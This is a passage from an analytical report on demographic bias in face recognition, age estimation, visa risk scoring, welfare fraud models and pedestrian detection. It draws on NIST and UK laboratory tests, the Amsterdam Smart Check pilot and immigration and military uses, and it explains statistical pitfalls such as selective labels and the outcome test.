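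Cognitec said it was not allowed to comment on the Home Office project, but that demographic bias affects every algorithm NIST has tested, that the causes are complex and often involve image quality, and that its own bias is low compared with products of similar accuracy. NIST's 2025 figures partly support the last claim. On the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality between groups (lower is better), Cognitec scored 0.55 for 17-year-olds. Similarly accurate products from Idemia scored about the same, and those from Innovatrics scored around 0.7. The lowest score, 0.13, belonged to a product that passed 52 percent of all 17-year-olds, so a low score does not by itself make a product good. Image quality cannot fully explain the bias, because the regional gap also appears in the well-lit office photographs.

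The products are also changing quickly. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that average errors and demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms. Figures from 2025 may therefore overstate the errors of whichever product British officers use in 2027.

The Home Office has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review its tests and trials, but no results from the 2026 trials appear to be public. In October, the campaign group Foxglove said that the Home Secretary was refusing to publish the impact assessments (*Email Shabana Mahmood*, 2026). A useful trial would compare how often officers misjudge children with and without the estimate, separately for each region and sex. It would also need the children's true ages. For young people without documents, the best substitute is often a local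 authority's assessment, which can itself be wrong.

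## Face recognition, from laboratory tests to police, immigration and war

Police, immigration agents and soldiers mostly use face software to find out who a person is, which is a different task from age estimation and from the one behind the best-known finding of racial bias in such software. Three tasks are easy to confuse:

- *Classification* guesses an attribute, such as sex or age, from a single photograph.
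- *Verification* compares a face with one claimed identity, as when a passport gate checks a traveller against the passport photograph.
- *Identification* compares a face with every picture in a database and returns those that score above the threshold.

In identification, a false positive is a search that returns somebody although the person sought is not in the database. The risk grows with the database. If the software wrongly matches two strangers' pictures with probability f, a search of N pictures returns at least one wrong match with probability

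1 − (1 − f)^N

which is about N × f while that product is small. (The formula treats comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true.) Suppose f is 1 in 10 million for group A and 1 in a million for group B. A bank that verifies one customer at a time would hardly notice either. In a search of 180,000 pictures, the false positive rates are 1.8 and 16 percent. In a search of 19 million, they are 85 and nearly 100 percent, so the tenfold ratio has almost vanished because the search now fails nearly everyone.

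### Gender Shades and NIST's 2019 tests

*Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces by sex. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but the worst of them misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

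People often use this result to predict failures in identification. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) cite it in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* to warn that American immigration agents' face searches will misidentify Black migrants. Both kinds of failure may come from training software on mostly light-skinned faces. But software that mistakes a woman for a man might still tell her apart from every other woman, and Buolamwini and Gebru did not measure how often software confuses one person with another.

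In 2019, NIST's Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka reported tests of 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs. *Gender Shades* helped to prompt the tests, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. Most algorithms had their highest false positive rates for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and their lowest for East Europeans. Women generally had higher false positive rates than men. In searches of American police photographs, Black women had the highest false positive rates.

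A reader of *Gender Shades* who expected Black women to fare worst in police searches would have been right about most products, with important exceptions. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter. Some very accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. Which groups had the most false negatives also depended on the quality of the photographs. In American police photographs, Black people had some of the lowest false negative rates, but in poorer photographs from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates than others.

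### The British police database

British police forces run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They submit stills from security cameras, doorbells or phones, and the software looks for similar faces among about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The software comes from Cognitec, whose age estimation product the Home Office later bought for asylum cases. The version in use dates from 2020.

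In December 2025 the government published an independent test of it, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photographs of 401 recruits, who were actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. With a threshold, the results were as follows:

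| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

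At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04 percent for white subjects, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects. The rate for Black subjects combines 0.4 percent for men and 9.9 percent for women. *Gender Shades* had pointed to a problem for Black women but not for Asian men, who had the second-highest rate.

At this threshold, the rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is very uncertain because only 60 of the recruits were Black women and the rate for white women was barely above zero. At 0.70 the ratio fell to about 5, while the difference between the two rates grew from 10 to 57 percentage points. At a strict threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software missed 17 percent of the Black men who were in the database and only 1 percent of the Asian men.

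A false positive here harms someone in the database, not the person in the submitted picture. If police search for an unknown Black woman, the people who come up wrongly will mostly be other Black women. The laboratory estimated who would come up first at a threshold of 0.70 if police searched for each group in proportion to arrests. In the arrest figures it used, Black women are about 1 percent of those arrested, yet they would be 9 percent of the top false candidates. White men are 69 percent of arrests and would be 29 percent of the candidates. (The laboratory's database held equal numbers from each group, which probably inflates the minorities' shares.)

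If police searched for every group equally often, Black women would be 37 percent of those candidates. The laboratory therefore notes that the choice of whom to search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias. That choice was uneven in South Wales, where officers photograph people with a smartphone and search for them on the spot. Members of ethnic minorities were 24 percent of the people scanned in 2025, but 11 percent of those arrested and about 7 percent of the population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. At those rates, even an unbiased algorithm would produce about four times as many false matches per head for them as for white people.

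### How police forces got the threshold lowered

Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision a month after making it.

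On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would lose only about 7 percent of the correct matches, whereas the police lost three quarters of all their results. Most of the lost results may have been false, or blurred stills may score so much lower than the laboratory's clear photographs that the higher threshold also removed many correct matches. The published documents do not show which explanation is right, and the forces' complaint is much stronger if many correct matches were lost.

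The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters what threshold the police now use. But the *Summary* puts the software's success rate at the police setting above 99 percent when the right person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the gaps between groups were large. The real database is also about 100 times the size of the laboratory's. By the rule that false positives grow in proportion to the number of pictures, the overall false positive rate of 0.2 percent at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20 percent.

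The Home Office replies that matches are only intelligence, and that a trained operator and an investigator check each one before police act. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knows how many people police questioned by mistake. A year later, police inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence, and that in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on one (Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026)). So people do check matches, but not consistently, and the laboratory did not test whether their checks work equally well for every group.

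In the United States, such checks have already failed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes wrongful arrests, mostly of people who were not white, though police also jailed a white grandmother from Tennessee for nearly six months. It also reports that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid searched customers' faces against a list of suspected shoplifters, and that federal regulators noted higher false positive rates in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities. This civilian failure was a better warning for the police than *Gender Shades*, because searching a shop's watchlist is the same task as searching a police watchlist.

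### A replacement without the gap

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on the same photographs. Every correct match scored at least 3,981, and no wrong match scored above 3,051. At any threshold between those scores, the software found everyone who was in the database and returned nobody else, so there was no gap between any groups.

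This is good evidence that a known failure need not recur. The recruits and most other conditions were the same, but a gap that had looked severe disappeared with a different product. Anyone who predicted from the Cognitec result that the next police algorithm would misidentify Black women at similar settings would have been wrong, at least on these photographs.

The old pattern does reappear when the threshold is much too low, with the same group most at risk of a false match as with Cognitec's software. At a setting that gave an overall false positive rate of 5 percent, the rate was 9.1 percent for Black women and 3.2 percent for white women, although the variation among groups was not statistically significant. When the threshold was much too high, the software missed Black women more often than Black men, whereas Cognitec's had tended to miss Black men more often.

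The laboratory's photographs were also sharp. Correct matches would score lower in blurred stills, and the best wrong match would probably score higher in a database of 19 million, so the two ranges of scores could overlap. Police would then again have to choose between missing suspects and following false leads. The inspectors still described the police algorithm as biased in November 2026, which suggests the forces they visited had not yet switched.

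### From a test to the street

Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. Essex Police used a system from Corsight, an Israeli company. In its equality assessment, Essex Police (2026) listed, among other evidence, American test results from July 2022 that the supplier had provided during procurement. University of Cambridge researchers then sent nearly 200 recruits past the cameras during a real deployment. Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reports that the system recognised only about half of those on the watchlist and was significantly more likely to recognise Black people than others. The force stopped using the system and now thinks an updated algorithm has corrected the problem.

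This was a disparity in correct matches. If everyone on a watchlist belongs there, the system misses a larger share of wanted white people, so the police arrest a larger share of wanted Black people. Someone reasoning from *Gender Shades* would probably have expected the system to recognise dark-skinned faces less well, not better.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) was much more favourable. The laboratory replayed video of its recruits walking through London and Cardiff in 2022. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments had used, the software recognised 89 percent of those on the watchlist. With 18,000 people on the watchlist, it would raise a false alert for about one passer-by in 5,700. The laboratory judged the software equitable at this threshold because no difference between groups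 was statistically significant.

That verdict depends on very few errors. At threshold 55, the software raised seven false alerts, all on three recruits, two of them Black and one Asian. The published rates imply that one Black woman caused five of the seven, in about ten walks past the camera. Some people evidently resemble someone on the list and would trigger alerts repeatedly, which can't be seen from a low average rate. At threshold 40, where there were enough errors to compare, the false positive rate against a list of 180,000 was 10.24 percent for Black women and 0.24 percent for white women. The recognition rate at 55 ranged from 94 percent for Black men down to 86 percent for white men, a difference in the same direction as in Essex, although it could be chance.

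The recognition rate was 89 percent in the replayed video but only about half in Essex, which is a reason for caution about such tests, although the software version and threshold may have differed. The laboratory had asked its recruits not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, and all five days of filming were sunny. Even so, the rate ranged from 84 to 93 percent between days, varying slightly more than it did between demographic groups.

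### Mobile Fortify

American immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases and returns biographical details, including whether the person has an order of removal. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that the app has made mistakes and that agents have used it on American citizens. An immigration official testified in court that agents scanned one detained woman twice and got two different names, both wrong.

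How agents treat a match matters at least as much as how often matches are wrong. In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said officials had told the committee that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) regarded an apparent match as a "definitive" finding of someone's status, and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate. If agents follow that rule, they remove the check that British police rely on. When the app misses someone, an agent might also take the lack of a record as a sign that the person is in the country unlawfully.

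No error rates by race or sex appear to be public for the app. The Department of Homeland Security has named the app's supplier as NEC, a Japanese company whose NeoFace software British police also use. Computer Weekly reported that the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test of NeoFace found a false positive rate of one in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 at the recommended setting, and significantly more false positives for Black subjects at lower thresholds. These results are a reason to test the app for the same gap, but they do not establish its error rate, because the version, threshold and databases may all differ.

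Database size alone could greatly affect how often a search returns the wrong person. Cox reports that ICE plans a second app, for more than a thousand local police agencies, that would search hundreds of millions of images. At the error rate from the British test, a search of 200 million images would return a wrong candidate for about 96 percent of people who were not among them. ICE would need a far stricter threshold than the British one, and the effect on the gap between groups would have to be measured again. British immigration officers, by contrast, will use live face recognition under published rules that include accuracy thresholds, according to McConvey (2026) in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*.

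Gurmu and colleagues' second argument concerns whom agents scanned. They write that during the operation in Minnesota in early 2026, agents profiled residents by race and scanned people in places the agents took to be immigrant spaces. If that is right, Black migrants would suffer more wrong matches even if the app were equally accurate for everyone.

### Face recognition in Gaza

In March 2024 the New York Times reported that Israeli military intelligence was running a face recognition programme in Gaza with Corsight's technology. Its sources were intelligence officers, military officials and soldiers, most of them anonymous. They said the programme began as a search for hostages and then turned to finding people with ties to Hamas, partly with cameras at checkpoints. One officer said it had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. Others said Corsight's software struggled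 with grainy footage and hidden faces, so they also used Google Photos, a consumer product. These accounts don't include an error rate, either overall or by demographic group.

In the best-known case, soldiers picked the poet Mosab Abu Toha out of a crowd at a checkpoint in November 2023, called him by his full name, detained him for two days and beat him, by his account. Officials told the paper that a camera had recognised him and that he was on a list of wanted people. The soldiers later released him and told him it had been a mistake. Since they had his name right, the error was apparently in the list, not the match. A laboratory test takes the watchlist as given, so it could not have detected this error.

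The British result supports only a fairly narrow prediction. If an army used Apollo 4 at threshold 55 on a sunny street, with a list of 18,000 and people who did not hide their faces, false alerts should be rare. Published accounts do not give the version, threshold or list size used in Gaza, and the reported use began more than two years before the test. The laboratory also reports results only for Asian (mainly Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi), Black and white subjects, with no category for Arabs. Nearly everyone at a checkpoint in Gaza is Palestinian, so a comparison between British ethnic groups would be of little use for predicting who suffers there. Differences between men and women, or between younger and older adults, might matter more.

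An army may also choose a lower threshold than the police. At threshold 55, with a list of 18,000 people, Apollo 4 would wrongly flag about 17 of every 100,000 people not on the list. At threshold 40 it would wrongly flag about 290, while the share of listed people it recognised would rise from 89 to 95 percent. British police guidance suggests that fewer than one person in 1,000 should trigger a false alert, and the rate for Black women would exceed that limit at the lower threshold. A commander who fears missing a fighter more than detaining a civilian might still choose the lower threshold, and the same software would no longer count as equitable by the laboratory's standard.

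## Risk scores for travellers, visa applicants and benefit claimants

A tester can look up whether two photographs show the same person, but a visa office cannot look up whether an applicant will overstay, so it has to estimate this from what happened with earlier applicants. Lenders estimate defaults in the same way, and some welfare departments have tried using the method to estimate errors in benefit claims. If civilian failures predict failures in coercive uses anywhere, they should do so here, because the method is nearly the same.

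An agency builds a risk score by collecting past cases, labelling each as good or bad, and looking for features that were more common among the bad ones. Software may find these features, or officials may write them as rules. The agency then rates new applicants on the features and sets a threshold above which they get closer scrutiny. Nationality, travel history and past refusals can affect a score twice, first as facts about the applicant and then, less visibly, through the statistics that determine which features count as risky.

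ETIAS is the European Union's planned travel authorisation for visitors who need no visa. Under the chapter of its law on *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist*, the EU may build risk indicators from age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, education and occupation. It may not base an indicator on race or religion, or solely on sex or age, but the law does not prohibit indicators based solely on nationality. The European Commission defines the risks partly from groups' rates of overstaying and refusal. Because officials decide whom to refuse, a group they distrust without good reason will have a high refusal rate even if its members rarely overstay.

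How much nationality will count is unsettled. According to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* (2026), the board that gives guidance on fundamental rights lists nationality and city of residence as prohibited indicators because they can stand in for race. Its example is an applicant from Detroit, where most people are Black. There are no results to examine yet. The EU postponed the launch indefinitely in August 2026 (Euronews, *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again*, 2026), and there was still no date in October (Rowland, *ETIAS*, 2026).

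### Britain's visa streaming tool

The UK has more of a record. From 2015 the Home Office used a "streaming tool", a series of yes/no questions, to rate visa applications green, amber or red. Staff fed it with data on known immigration abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions, and with nationality. The UK's borders inspectorate published these figures for visit visas at the Croydon office in early 2017, in ICIBI's *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*:

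| Rating | Applications | Refused | Daily target for decisions per officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% | 25 |

The refusal rates don't prove that the tool worked, because the rating itself may have caused some of the difference by bringing closer scrutiny, which finds more faults. An officer who met the targets spent three times as long on a red application as on a green one, and red and amber cases also got extra checks, such as calls to employers. Officers granted nearly half of the red applications, so they did not simply follow the rating. In settlement cases, where people apply to live in the UK, they granted a higher share of red applications (72 percent) than of amber ones (62.5 percent), the opposite of what a useful rating would produce.

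The inspectors worried more about confirmation bias. When they disputed certain decisions, managers appeared to justify them by citing the rating. At a later inspection, inspectors found that Croydon granted 99.5 percent of applications rated green, and they doubted that officers had assessed each one on its merits, according to EIN, an information service on British immigration law.

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, challenged the tool in court. The group argued that applicants with "suspect" nationalities were more likely to be refused, and that the Home Office then used the high refusal rate to keep those nationalities on the suspect list, according to Monckton Chambers (2020), whose barristers represented it. The Home Office withdrew the tool that August in response to the claim, so no court ruled on the argument. This feedback loop is a credible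 account of how the tool could go wrong, but the inspection figures don't break down errors by nationality, and nobody has published a measurement of the loop's effect.

The first replacement ignored nationality. It treated an application as simple if the applicant met at least three of four conditions: recent travel or residence in certain countries, a trip costing no more than a tenth of annual income, two years of steady work, and a stay of under a month. In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination. Neal (2023) reports in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that a nationality can join the list because of its asylum claims or its past refusals, so part of the old feedback loop, in which refusals lead to more scrutiny, is still possible.

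Neal's inspectors thought the new system appeared to comply with equality law and that officers generally decided cases on their merits. They were less satisfied with some of the profiles used to select applications for closer scrutiny. The Home Office justified one broad profile by saying that about 6 percent of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. This figure measures actual asylum claims rather than officials' earlier suspicions, but it also means that about 94 percent of matching applicants had not claimed asylum.

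A rule in the Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V))* (2023) may also skew the records. Junior caseworkers, who handle simple applications, can grant a visa but not refuse one. If they have doubts, they must pass the case to a senior colleague. This protects applicants, but it also means that refusing a simple case takes an extra step that refusing a complex one does not.

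Malhotra (2024), a minister, told Parliament in *Visas* that neither the old tool nor its successor uses AI. That may well be right, but a feedback loop can form without AI, because it needs only a list of risky groups and someone who updates the list from past decisions.

### Learning only about the people one searches

The loop arises from selective labels, meaning that an agency knows the outcome only for the people it chose to act on. Suppose 10,000 travellers from each of two groups, A and B, cross a border in a year, and 2 percent of each group carry contraband. Out of habit, officers search three times as many people from group B as from group A, choosing them at random within each group.

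| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Carrying contraband | 200 | 200 |
| Searched | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Recorded hits | 20 | 60 |
| Recorded hits per 1,000 travellers | 2 | 6 |
| Recorded hits per 100 searches | 2 | 2 |

A model that treats everyone without a recorded hit as innocent will score group B as three times as risky. If the agency divides next year's 4,000 searches in proportion to recorded hits, it will again search 1,000 people from group A and 3,000 from group B, and the new records will seem to confirm the old ones. The disparity will persist but not grow. If the agency instead sends every search to the group with the higher score, it will record 80 hits in group B and none in group A, leaving it with no new evidence that anyone in group A carries anything.

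As the last row of the table suggests, one remedy is to train the model only on people whom officers searched. This works here because the searches were random within each group, but real officers search people who look suspicious to them. If they search group A only on a strong tip and group B for little reason, hits per search will be higher in group A. The bias will then reverse, and the model will overestimate group A's risk relative to group B's.

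Lenders also have selective labels, but they lack outcomes for the people they distrust. A bank records whether its borrowers repay or default, so if it trusts a group too much, the defaults appear in its accounts and the next model can correct for them. It cannot see how many of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A customs officer instead learns about the people he distrusts enough to search. An empty search is evidence that he was wrong, provided somebody records it, but a smuggler he waves through usually leaves no record.

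Visa decisions are more like loan decisions than searches. A country that records exits can find out which visitors overstayed, and the EU finished introducing a system for this in April 2026. A refused applicant, however, cannot prove that she would have kept the rules, just as a rejected borrower cannot prove that she would have repaid. She might point to trips to other countries, but that becomes harder if governments share their suspicions about travellers. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, analysed a leaked draft agreement under which the EU and the United States would automatically exchange travellers' data, including risk assessments. One agency could then rely on another's mistaken label. The same can happen within a single government. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records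 from Maine that show how data held by American immigration enforcement can be used in border screening.

Canada has limited what a learned model may do in one such system. IRCC, its immigration department, has a tool for visitor records that can determine that routine applicants are eligible, using rules that officers helped to write or that software learned from past files. An officer still makes the final decision. For all other cases, the tool uses only the rules developed with officers, and people make the full assessment. A bias in the learned part would mostly make some groups wait longer, which is unfair but much less serious than marking them as suspects.

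### The Amsterdam pilot

The best evidence on a risk score in live use comes from Amsterdam, which tried harder than most governments to build a fair one. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports) gives the technical analysis.

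The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to select welfare applications for investigation by staff who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. The model used 15 features, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and flagged anyone with a score above 0.56.

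These labels were selective in the way just described. More than half of the training cases counted as "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the people on welfare. The city admitted that the label was also partly a matter of opinion.

The city defined fairness as an equal *false positive share*, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group, not just by its blameless members as in the false positive rate. For the first model, Lighthouse Reports gives these figures:

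| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared about 30 percent worse than Dutch applicants on the city's measure and 70 percent worse on the false positive rate. The second gap is larger because, by these figures, 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of Dutch applicants counted as investigation-worthy. A smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants were therefore blameless, and the wrong flags fell on that smaller group. The city's measure understated the disparity for blameless applicants.

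Even so, the city found the bias in 2022, when it ran the model on about a year of earlier applications and had experts re-examine those the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 percent more likely than women. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they erred in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

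Engineers then reweighted the training data, giving non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more among cases worth investigating, and doing the reverse among other cases. This weakens any link the model can learn between being worth investigating and features common among non-Western applicants. In testing, the difference by nationality almost vanished, but the difference between men and women did not, and the false positive rate for full-time parents moved further from the rate for other applicants. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

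The live pilot in mid-2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, because cases worth investigating were much rarer among real applicants than in the training data. A higher threshold would have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may account for some of it. If the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of 800 men and 12.2 percent of 800 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The results are also less reliable because the city ran the tests itself, for privacy reasons, and could not fully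 reproduce its earlier ones. Even with these doubts, the city could not show that the model was fair, as it had promised itself it would.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, although the project manager wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultants Deloitte. The work went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that returning the work to them was also a biased decision.

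An earlier welfare model in Rotterdam was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. A prediction that Amsterdam's models would have the same biases would have been right about parents throughout, about migrants only in the first model, and about women only in the live one. Both cities are Dutch and used the software for the same purpose, so they have much more in common than a bank and a border. It would have been correct throughout to predict that *some* group would be wrongly flagged more often, but an engineer who relied on Rotterdam's results to decide which bias to correct would have corrected the wrong one by the summer of 2023.

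### The outcome test

An agency that has results only for the people it searched can still compute its hit rate, the share of searches that find something. The *outcome test* compares hit rates between groups. If officers search group B on weaker suspicion, more of those searches should find nothing, so a lower hit rate in group B counts as a sign of bias against that group.

Amsterdam's first model was far more likely to flag blameless non-Dutch applicants than blameless Dutch ones. Yet the test would suggest bias against the Dutch, because the hit rate was 60 percent for Dutch applicants and 67 percent for non-Dutch ones.

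The test can mislead even when officers judge every traveller's risk perfectly. Suppose they search everyone with at least a 10 percent chance of carrying contraband, whatever the group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Searched, with a 50% risk | 100 | 20 |
| Searched, with a 10% risk | 100 | 180 |
| Expected hits | 50 + 10 = 60 | 10 + 18 = 28 |
| Hit rate | 30% | 14% |

The officers apply one standard, but the test indicates bias against group B. Suppose they then become biased against group A and search another 100 of its members, who have only a 5 percent risk. Group A's hit rate falls to 65 in 300, or 22 percent, which is still well above group B's, so the test misses the bias against group A and still wrongly indicates bias against group B. The test fails because a hit rate averages over everyone searched, including the obvious cases, while a double standard shows only in how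 officers treat the people they were least sure about.

The hit-rate test can fail more simply with visas. If a refusal counts as a hit, an officer who distrusts a nationality will refuse more of its applicants, so bias raises the hit rate instead of lowering it. The red applications at Croydon had a "hit rate" of 51 percent by that measure, but it is impossible to tell how many of the refused applicants would have gone home on time.

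Random checks would help with both selective labels and the outcome test. An agency could investigate a small random sample from each group, whatever their scores, and learn how often the score is wrong about people who would not normally be investigated. Amsterdam could have done this with a tolerable number of checks. Welfare recipients and their advocates on the city's Participation Council put fraud at about 3 percent of applications, so 1,000 random checks in a group would find around 30 cases. If only one traveller in 10,000 were dangerous, an agency would need 10,000 random searches, on average, to find one, so it would have to search a great many innocent people to learn whether its score was fair.

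## Tests of target recognition

Target recognition is easier to test than a risk score, because a tester can park a tank in a field and see whether the software finds it. A camera, heat sensor or radar produces an image. A detector, usually a neural network trained on pictures that people have labelled, then draws boxes around parts of the image and gives each box a label, such as "tank" or "person", and a confidence score. The operator doesn't see boxes that score below a chosen threshold.

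OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a target recognition system in use at an American army base in 2020. Software scanned satellite images and suggested a target, soldiers agreed that it was a decommissioned tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Other systems detect missiles, ships, buildings or people. Detecting a person does not establish whether that person is a fighter, which is a separate judgement and much harder to test.

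An autonomous weapon's failure to detect a civilian can keep that person from being targeted, but it can endanger them if they are standing beside a target. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of a book about the Pentagon's Project Maven, recounts a case in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. Maven detected him in the same video in less than a second. Software that fast could save bystanders, but it would not protect the kinds of people it fails to detect.

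### Pedestrian detection for cars

Self-driving cars need software that finds people in street scenes. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) compared how well eight detectors found light-skinned and dark-skinned pedestrians in American images. They scored the detectors on average precision, a measure out of 100 that rewards finding people without raising false alarms. The mean score was 59.2 for light-skinned pedestrians and 54.6 for dark-skinned ones.

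The size of that gap depends on how closely the software's box must match the true box. Testers measure the overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. When Wilson and colleagues required an overlap of at least 75 percent, the scores were 67.1 for light skin and 55.9 for dark skin, but at 50 percent they were 92.0 and 91.4. So the detectors found dark-skinned people about as well as light-skinned people but drew their boxes less exactly. The test images included only 100 dark-skinned people, and Wilson and colleagues calculated that they would need about 4,000 dark-skinned people and 12,000 light-skinned people to confirm a gap of 5 points.

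A larger study first seemed to confirm the bias, then largely withdrew that finding. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported that eight detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. In the revised version of October 2024, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the detectors missed 29.7 percent of dark-skinned pedestrians and 30.2 percent of light-skinned ones. The gap was significant for three detectors, all of which missed light-skinned people more often. Li and colleagues required an overlap of 50 percent, as in the earlier study's looser test, and their revised result agrees with the result of that test.

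At least part of the original claim is still repeated after the revision. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) lists a higher miss rate for darker skin among the known biases of pedestrian detectors. The evidence is more consistent for software that finds faces in a picture. According to *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), earlier studies of that task tend to find that dark-skinned people are at a disadvantage, but their findings on women conflict. The evidence is probably more consistent for faces because they are mostly skin, whereas clothing covers most of a distant pedestrian.

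The finding about children held up much better. In the revised study, the detectors missed 43.9 percent of children and 23.8 percent of adults, and the gap was significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Even the detector that missed the fewest adults, 5.1 percent, missed 26.6 percent of children. Li and colleagues think the main cause is size, because children take up less of the picture and detectors are worse at finding small objects.

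The detectors missed women and men at about the same rate by day, but at night they missed 36.6 percent of women and 33.2 percent of men. An audit that used only daytime pictures would have found little difference between the sexes.

Small image size is plausibly a problem for drones too. If each pixel covers 5 centimetres, an adult 1.7 metres tall seen from the side is 34 pixels high, and a child of 1.15 metres is 23. Li and colleagues left out anyone under 50 pixels, so their study would have excluded both. Someone seen from directly above would cover even fewer pixels. The 20-point gap that Li and colleagues found is therefore a good reason to test military detectors on children, but it is a poor estimate of the gap those tests would find.

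These studies report only how often detectors miss people in each group, because a false detection, such as a box drawn around a lamp-post, belongs to no group. They are therefore evidence about overlooked bystanders, but not about whether software would mistake some civilians for fighters more often than others, and this limitation matters more for weapons than for cars.

### The Air Force's missile test

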